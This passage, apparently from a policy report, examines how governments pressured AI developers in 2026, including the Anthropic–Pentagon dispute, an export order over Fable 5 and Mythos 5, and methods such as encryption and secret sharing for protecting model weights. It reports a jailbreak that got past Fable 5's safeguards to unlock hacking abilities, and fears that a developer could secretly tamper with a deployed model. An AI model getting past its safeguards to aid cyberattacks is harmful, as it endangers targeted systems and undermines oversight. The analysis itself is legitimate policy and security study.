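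Industry groups say it goes too far. A study by the think tank ECIPE put the cost at €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* notes that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon and Google, paid for the research. Rewriting software makes up 69 per cent of ECIPE's total, and much of that total depends on the Commission using a power to extend the rules to private companies in banking, energy, health and transport. The estimate is probably closer to a worst case than a forecast. Still, customers have to pay to rewrite software for a new cloud before any foreign government has made a threat.

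The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on the Cloud and AI Development Act on 11 November. They want common EU standards and accredited auditors because they fear that providers will choose whichever national label is easiest to get, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Parliamentary committees were due to debate the draft on 1 December (Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*). The draft is not yet Parliament's position, and member states must also agree before the act becomes law.

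The levels apply mainly to what governments buy, so they would not directly protect an AI developer that rents chips. A developer could still rent from a certified provider, and the certificate would be more informative than the word "sovereign" in an advertisement is now. The developer would have to ask for level 2 or higher, because a US government order could still shut down a data centre that meets level 1.

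## Orders and penalties aimed at the developer

A developer's home state can also act on the company directly. It can stop buying the developer's models and tell its contractors to do the same. Emergency law may let it order the developer to supply them. It can also require a licence before foreigners use a model, or ask to examine a new model before release. Between February and June 2026, the US government took or threatened all of these steps, mostly against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

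### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block uses it objected to. The Pentagon had accepted the limits while giving Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

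In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, called the concerns understandable but said his other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Armed forces have good reason to worry about such a veto, since a supplier might object in the middle of a war.

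On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them first. It is doubtful whether the Act also lets the president strike out a supplier's conditions. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms. Hegseth's two threats also contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

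Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Both men gave the military up to six months to switch suppliers, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. Several agencies cut off access to Claude the same day.

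### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth's formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces. Congress passed it in 2010 to let the head of the Pentagon exclude suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage sensitive military computer systems. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The designation kept Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems. Hegseth had announced that he would also stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business, but section 3252 does not give him that power.

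The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under a separate procurement law. Anthropic challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Anthropic sued over the other measures in a district court in California on 9 March.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the two announcements and the section 3252 designation. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge, so that designation stayed in force.

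Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version must pass the Pentagon's own tests before it replaces the old one.

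The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. This worry has some basis, because testing may not catch everything in a system as opaque as a large AI model. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other such model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public statements.

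Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and violated section 3252. She relied partly on the government's conduct. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract, and in April White House officials had discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers, and ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken only interim steps or no action.

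The judgment does not settle the whole dispute. The government's appeal against the March injunction is on hold until the D.C. Circuit rules, and that court had not ruled when Lin gave judgment. If it upholds the other designation, Anthropic could still be unable to bid for some government work even if it wins in California.

The government has since tried to address the risk of supplier interference more generally. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or secretly change an AI system they depend on, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. This instruction covers every supplier, and an agency can apply it without accusing anyone of disloyalty.

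### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days so that officials can look for dangerous abilities, especially in hacking. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. When the first dispute arose ten days later, the government had not yet published the procedures or defined which models the review covered.

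On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

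Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, then found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

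This was an "is informed" letter, a private notice with which the export-control agency BIS requires a single company to get a licence. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. That rule covers certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country.

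"Foreign person" here includes people in the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned both models off for everyone within hours because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

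Accounts differ on when Anthropic was given a 90-minute deadline that day. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic, who said that officials gave no details in their initial call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. HSF Kramer says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply after the order was issued. The earlier timing is more plausible, because it comes from someone close to the events and Anthropic described the order as taking effect immediately. If so, Anthropic had a short chance to withdraw Fable 5 before receiving a formal order.

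The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic used that chance. Administration officials told Fox Business that the company dismissed their concerns and that Amodei was said to be unreachable at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

Talks went on almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the order and who would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, available from Rep. Liccardo's office).

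On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the controls, although its safeguards were stronger. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and users around the world regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

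### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one technical change and four commitments. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that in over 99 per cent of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and misuse, set aside staff and significant compute for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

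It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic conceded under pressure. It had already worked with the government on testing models for nearly two years, and two days before the order Amodei had publicly called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases". When he withdrew the controls, he referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach foreign military users, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Neither statement listed conditions.

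### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said that a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated it, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business also reports that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If that was true, waiting weeks for a formal rule would have been dangerous, and an immediate order was easier to defend.

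Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow. At first it said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. On this evidence, cutting off Fable 5 kept very little from a foreign intelligence service.

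Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covered only the behaviour in Amazon's report. Someone who kept using the bypass might have obtained more. The government published no test results of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that does such evaluations. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's own results could do much to settle the disagreement.

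Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. A cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said the company had written the government's legal case for it. But a warning that a model could be dangerous without safeguards is not evidence that its safeguards have failed.

### Is remote use an export?

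Export law covers some disclosures that never cross a border. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's home country. For example, if model weights are controlled, giving a copy to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada.

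Ordinary users send requests to a model over the internet and get answers, but the weights stay on the developer's or cloud provider's machines. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such use is hard to call a release of the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and three of its advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The AI Diffusion Framework would have controlled the weights of some models but not access to a running model.

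Commerce could reply that access can reveal much of what a model has learned. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay in Harvard Law Review answers this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from a program's machine-readable form, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that form.

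*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory would give Commerce a firmer basis for restricting dangerous answers. But to justify cutting off all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep such answers from foreign users. Lutnick's letter did not identify which controlled items the models would help anyone build.

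The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it was still pending at the end of June. It is not among the three bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the annual defence bill. The vote suggests many members thought BIS lacked the power Lutnick claimed, although legislatures sometimes confirm a power an agency already has.

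Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which removed the immediate need for a ruling. By then he had used a doubtful power for 18 days without having to defend it in court.

### Speed and remedies

The table counts days from the announcements of 27 February and the export letter of 12 June.

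| Measure | Notice | Immediate effect | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and the section 3252 designation | Three days | Agencies drop Claude, contractors reconsider | Injunction after 27 days |
| Designation under the other procurement law | Three days | A further bar on government work | D.C. Circuit refuses interim relief |
| Threat to use the DPA | Three days | None | Hegseth never carries it out |
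| Export order on two models | At most a few hours | Both models go offline worldwide | Partial after 14 days, full after 18 |
| Request to stagger GPT-5.6 | Before release | Only approved partners get access at first | OpenAI expects wider release within weeks |

Litigation and negotiation took about the same time to produce results. Anthropic obtained its injunction 17 days after suing, and Lutnick withdrew the export order 18 days after sending it. HSF Kramer suggests that companies may do better by cooperating than by going to court. Anthropic's experience only partly supports this. It won the injunction without changing its contract terms, but by the end of the export dispute it had a stricter classifier and had made new commitments to the government.

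Anthropic may also have had less to gain from a lawsuit over the export order. In California it relied heavily on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or poorly reasoned agency decisions. Export-control law exempts most decisions made under it from that act, so a developer has to rely on narrower arguments, such as that the order violates the Constitution or that the agency had no authority at all to issue it. Winning does not always end the harm. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had made procedural errors when it listed Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, as a Chinese military company, but left the listing in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

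A blacklisting can hurt a developer well beyond the contracts it covers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the Pentagon's measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if fully applied, would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The injunction came early enough to prevent most of this loss, so the estimate remains untested.

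The export order did immediate harm, much of it to people outside the dispute. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Organisations in allied countries lost a tool they used to find weaknesses in their own systems, and Legion's Canadian employees lost access because of their nationality. Rozenshtein points out that the order also shut out some of the researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the safeguards. Foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again after 14 days, but the letter of 26 June did not lift the restriction on Fable 5 for them. Such orders also give skilled foreigners a reason to work elsewhere.

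Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, it could obey a similar order without turning a model off for Americans. The government would then face less opposition to such an order, because fewer voters and American companies would lose access.

### Were these episodes coercion?

Hegseth's ultimatum meets the definition of coercion because he demanded a change in Anthropic's terms, threatened a specific harm and set a deadline. Threatening only to let the contract lapse would have been ordinary bargaining, since no supplier is entitled to a customer. But he also threatened Anthropic's business with other agencies and private companies. Anthropic refused, and he carried out the threat, which served as a warning to other developers. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public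 example of the company.

Hegseth's threat to use the DPA was also coercive, although he never acted on it. The threat was easy to make but did not persuade Anthropic to give in. It later helped Anthropic in court, because Lin took it as evidence that the government did not really regard the company as a saboteur.

The export order is harder to classify. If the government only wanted to keep hacking abilities from foreign intelligence services, the order was a means of denial. But it was also coercive, whether or not it was justified, because Anthropic could end the harm from the order by changing its safeguards, and by the government's account officials had asked for a fix or a withdrawal before sending the letter. The lack of published criteria increased the pressure, because Anthropic could not know when it had done enough. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public, and a long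 shutdown could have deterred investors.

Later in June, the government put similar but milder pressure on OpenAI, asking it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI said it would start with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. Axios reports that OpenAI also called the government's reviews unsustainable.

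No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI. The company may have agreed because it shared their concerns about hacking or wanted a say in the new process. But Anthropic's models were still under export control at the time, so OpenAI could easily imagine that its own models might be restricted if it refused. If officials meant OpenAI to think so, the request was coercive even if nobody mentioned a penalty.

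Kessler made the connection more openly in July, when a member of Congress asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary review. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Executive Order 14409 still allows a developer to decline the review. But an export order could take the developer's newest model offline before a judge considers the case, even if the developer's lawyers expect to win.

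## Custody of model weights

Custody of model weights covers the powers to copy, run, change and delete them, and a state can gain one of these powers without the others. The US export order of June 2026, for example, took two of Anthropic's models offline. The government decided who could use the weights, but the files stayed where they were and the order gave no official a copy.

### Four powers

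A state that obtains a model's weights can copy them as often as it likes. It still needs suitable chips to run the model, and having the weights gives it no control over the version that the developer's customers use.

The June order gave the US government power over running the models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that legal commentators called this the first time a government had enforced export controls against access to a running model. They also cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and said that companies cooperate voluntarily, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

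Officials can also run a model just to test it. *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the government was pressing Meta to do the same. Testers can learn a lot by sending requests to a model, without having the weights file.

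A government might be able to force changes to a model without holding a copy of its weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers this possibility in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, asking whether the government could make the company retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. By default, the Act's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a retrained model looks much like a new product. The government could answer that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, one judge refused because Congress had not granted that authority. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act than the FBI had, but he regards the question as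 open.

A host state can order a data-centre operator to wipe the weights stored on its territory, but the model is permanently lost only if the developer has no copy elsewhere.

| Power | How a state could gain it alone | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Demand the file for an inspection | No |
| Run | Decide whom the developer may serve, or order a shutdown | Yes, although customers may have left |
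| Change | Order the developer to retrain the model | Yes, if the developer kept the earlier version |
| Delete | Order an operator to wipe the copies on its territory | Yes, if a copy survives elsewhere |

After a forced shutdown, the developer still has everything it needs to restart the model. Users got Fable 5 back within three weeks of its shutdown, for example. But if a state forces a developer to hand over a copy of the weights, the handover can't be reversed, because the state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. A court can order an agency to delete the file, but the agency may already have passed it to a contractor or an ally, or someone may have stolen it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours.

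Rozenshtein expects a company that receives an order under the Defense Production Act to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which can take only days. That works for a shutdown or a change in contract terms, but when the government demands a copy of its model weights, a developer has to get a ruling before it complies.

### Legal routes to the weights

In the United States, developers protect weights mainly as trade secrets. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover only some AI inventions. A trade secret is fragile property because its owner loses the right to it once the secret becomes public.

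The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that this protection covers trade secrets. The Environmental Protection Agency had required pesticide makers to submit data, and the Court ruled that if the law had promised to keep the data secret, the agency could not use it to approve a competitor's product without paying. A federal appeals court later struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, though the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

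These cases give a developer limited protection. They concern compensation more than secrecy, and Musser notes that the government may owe nothing if it acts in an emergency. The government can also make disclosure a condition of a licence without promising secrecy, though scholars disagree about whether this defeats a claim for compensation. Musser writes mainly about disclosure to the public. If officials demanded a copy of the weights but kept it secret, the developer would still have a trade secret, so a court might find that the government had taken less. The government could then get a copy for little or no compensation.

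Police who seize an encrypted server still need the key to read the files. Officials who take over a running data centre are in a stronger position, because the weights are already in use on the chips and the operator's staff may obey an order to keep the chips running.

A state that owns the developer does not need to demand anything from it. Hastings-Woodhouse studies a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The government would then hold all four powers. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes limits on how the government could use these powers, including a board of technical experts with legal authority to reject new training runs, and emergency pauses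 that either staff or leaders could start.

A state can also take ownership of a developer in stages. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard imagines a developer that loses investors during a fight with the government, accepts state loan guarantees and gives up board seats in return. The author, who reports having spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, expects the board eventually to replace a chief executive who refuses the government's requests. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that governments have usually sought control over the strategic uses of a technology rather than ownership of the science behind it. If so, states will try to control who runs models more often than they try to own developers.

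A foreign state with a large market can make access to the weights a condition of selling there. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code. The Commission's draft of the detailed rules went further, listing model weights, hosting infrastructure, and access to inspect and modify the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Commission would have to specify in each decision which of these it wanted and on what conditions.

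Regulators have good reasons to examine a model more closely than an ordinary user can. For example, a filter may hide behaviour that would return if someone removed the filter. But regulators can often examine the weights under supervision on the developer's own machines, where they can run and even change a test version without taking a copy away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that features built into chips could eventually let outsiders run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights. A developer that offers such an arrangement early gives the regulator less reason to ask for a copy of the weights.

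### Pressure on people with access

A state can also approach an employee who has a password or can approve a transfer. The employee's managers may never hear about it, and no company lawyer will have checked whether the demand is lawful.

China has the most visible restrictions on AI staff. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Agencies chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In the autumn Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)).

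Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the ministry responsible did not respond to requests for comment. Because both come from the same news agency, the later report does not independently confirm the earlier one. Neither describes a complete ban on travel, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions cover.

The evidence for exit bans is firmer because China has published the rules. Since 15 September 2026, officials have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can face a ban of six months to three years after returning. China's internet regulator said the rules target people involved in illegal activities, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving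 over national security or tech export* (2026).

Founders have faced exit restrictions as well. Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. The Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China while investigating the deal. Beijing later ordered Meta to unwind the acquisition.

The officials in these reports want to keep know-how in China, and none of the reports describes them using a travel ban to obtain a password. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so nobody needs a password to get them. But officials could use the same restriction to obtain a password elsewhere. An official who decides whether an engineer's daughter can study abroad can ask for a favour in return, and can grant or withdraw the permission in a day.

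Democracies have related powers over foreigners. American AI companies employ many people on temporary visas, and jhallard suggests that the government could renew visas faster for cooperative companies and more slowly for others. The June 2026 order had already made access depend on nationality by barring Anthropic's own foreign staff from two models.

### What seized weights are worth

A state that seizes a model's weights does not get the people who made them, their tools or their training data. For this reason, jhallard calls a seized model a depreciating asset, and estimates that better closed models will exist within three months and that skilled hobbyists may be running something better at home within a year. These are one insider's impressions, not measurements, but they are consistent with how quickly developers replace their models.

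Improving a seized model is harder than running it. Much of what researchers know has never been written down, and a government can force people to come to work more easily than it can make them work well. Staff who resent a takeover may leave, work more slowly or spend their time on paperwork that protects them from blame. Money does not reliably solve the problem either. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars, yet jhallard judged in early 2026 that the company had still not caught up with the leading American labs.

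But a state may not need to improve the model. Even a country with little compute could run a copy for intelligence analysis or hacking, though not to serve millions of people. It could also retrain the model to remove safeguards, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Armed forces often prefer a reliable older system to the newest one. A state that wants the model for an attack may need it only for the first few months, so its later loss of value would offer little protection.

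Automation could make a laboratory's staff less important. A laboratory that depends on 200 researchers, in jhallard's example, is hard to control because they can quit. If 15 executives oversee mostly automated research, a government has fewer people to win over, and a seized model could help improve itself. For now, a state that wants lasting benefit from a model has more reason to pressure its developer than to seize the weights and lose the staff.

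### Encryption and protected hardware

Encryption at rest scrambles a stored file so that nobody can read it without the key, which is typically only 256 bits (32 bytes) long. The developer can store the encrypted weights in several countries without giving any of them a usable copy. A state that seizes a copy must also obtain the key to use it. To run the model, however, the developer must decrypt the weights and load them onto chips.

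Hardware-protected execution, also called confidential computing, is meant to protect the weights at this stage. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works on recent Nvidia chips. The main processor sets up an encrypted area of memory and withholds the keys from the machine's operator. The hardware also encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPUs and from one GPU to another. Before sending any weights, the developer can ask for a signed record of the software running on the machine, a check known as attestation. If the record shows unexpected software, the developer does not send the weights.

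The protection no longer slows computation much. Asad and Grunseid found that, on a server with eight GPUs, it slowed a well-configured model by about 1 to 3 per cent when serving users. Training became 10 to 13 per cent slower because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data. Poorly configured software ran 30 to 40 per cent slower. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they describe their comparison in detail and changed only the protection settings between runs. They did not measure traffic between servers, so the slowdown on a training cluster with thousands of machines is still unknown. They also did not test whether the protection withstands attack.

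Published descriptions disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia left this memory unprotected in the H100 and added encryption in the next generation, which the study could not yet test. *CloakLM* (2026), however, says the newer chips only control who may read the memory and leave the weights in it unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. This is the most specific of the three accounts, and a cautious developer should assume that someone who gets past the access controls can read the weights.

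The main weakness is physical access. Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. Those keys could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies said their products are not meant to stop attacks that require physical access. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and that whoever controls the host machine can stop the service at will.

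A host state can send people into the building, so this technology is weakest against the government most likely to want the weights stored there. It is more useful against a cloud provider's staff, or against a distant government that orders the provider to hand over any data the provider can read.

### Approval by several people and secret sharing

A developer can require several people to approve any transfer of the weights, so that pressuring one employee is not enough to obtain them. RAND's highest security level also forbids anyone from working alone near the weights. But if software enforces the approval requirement, an administrator who can rewrite that software may be able to bypass it.

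Secret sharing removes this weak point by dividing the key itself. In a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, each of $n$ holders gets a share, and any $k$ of them can recover the key. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025) sets out the method. The person dividing a secret number $s$ picks a prime $p$ larger than $n$ and any possible secret, then chooses random numbers $a_1$ to $a_{k-1}$ and forms the polynomial

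$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1} \pmod p .$$

The notation "mod $p$" means taking the remainder after division by $p$. Holder 1 gets $f(1)$, holder 2 gets $f(2)$, and so on. Any $k$ points determine the polynomial, and its value at zero is the secret. With only $k-1$ points, every possible secret fits equally well, so the holders learn nothing about it.

For example, when $k = 2$ the polynomial is a straight line. Let the secret be 7, the prime 11 and the random number 3, so that $f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$. The five holders receive 10, 2, 5, 8 and 0. Suppose holders 2 and 5 cooperate. The line goes from 2 to 0 in three steps, so its slope is $-2/3$. Dividing by 3 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 4, because $3 \times 4 = 12$ leaves a remainder of 1. The slope is therefore $-8$, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back two steps from holder 2's value gives $2 - 2 \times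 3 = -4$, which equals 7, the secret. Holder 2 alone knows only one point, and a line can be drawn from it to any of the 11 possible secrets.

A coercer who wants the key must win over $k$ holders. One who only wants to keep the developer from using it must leave fewer than $k$ willing holders, which means winning over $n-k+1$. Together these numbers are always

$$k + (n-k+1) = n+1 .$$

The table compares three thresholds for five holders. The percentages are based on an assumed one-in-five chance that each holder gives in to pressure, whatever the others do.

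| Threshold | Holders needed to obtain the key | Holders needed to block it | Sum | Chance of obtaining it | Chance of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.7% | 26% |

Raising the threshold makes it harder for a coercer to obtain the key but easier to block its use. The developer can make both harder only by adding holders. With nine holders and a threshold of five, a coercer needs five people either to obtain the key or to block its use, but the developer has to find nine trustworthy people and reach five of them whenever it needs the key.

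A developer that fears copying more than interruption should lean towards a threshold of 4 out of 5, because it cannot take back a disclosed key, while a holder who refuses today may agree next week. This argument fails if the holders destroy their shares. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) stresses that secret sharing tolerates some losses, but this threshold tolerates only one. Losing two shares would make the stored weights permanently unreadable, unless the developer had another way to decrypt them.

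The percentages also assume that holders give in independently, which is often the least realistic of the assumptions. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) points out that Shamir's scheme treats all holders as equally important and trustworthy. If three of five holders live in one country, its government can reach a threshold of three by ordering its own residents to hand over their shares. The developer should therefore count the governments a coercer would need to defeat or persuade, not the people. Choosing holders in different countries helps only if their governments are unlikely to act together.

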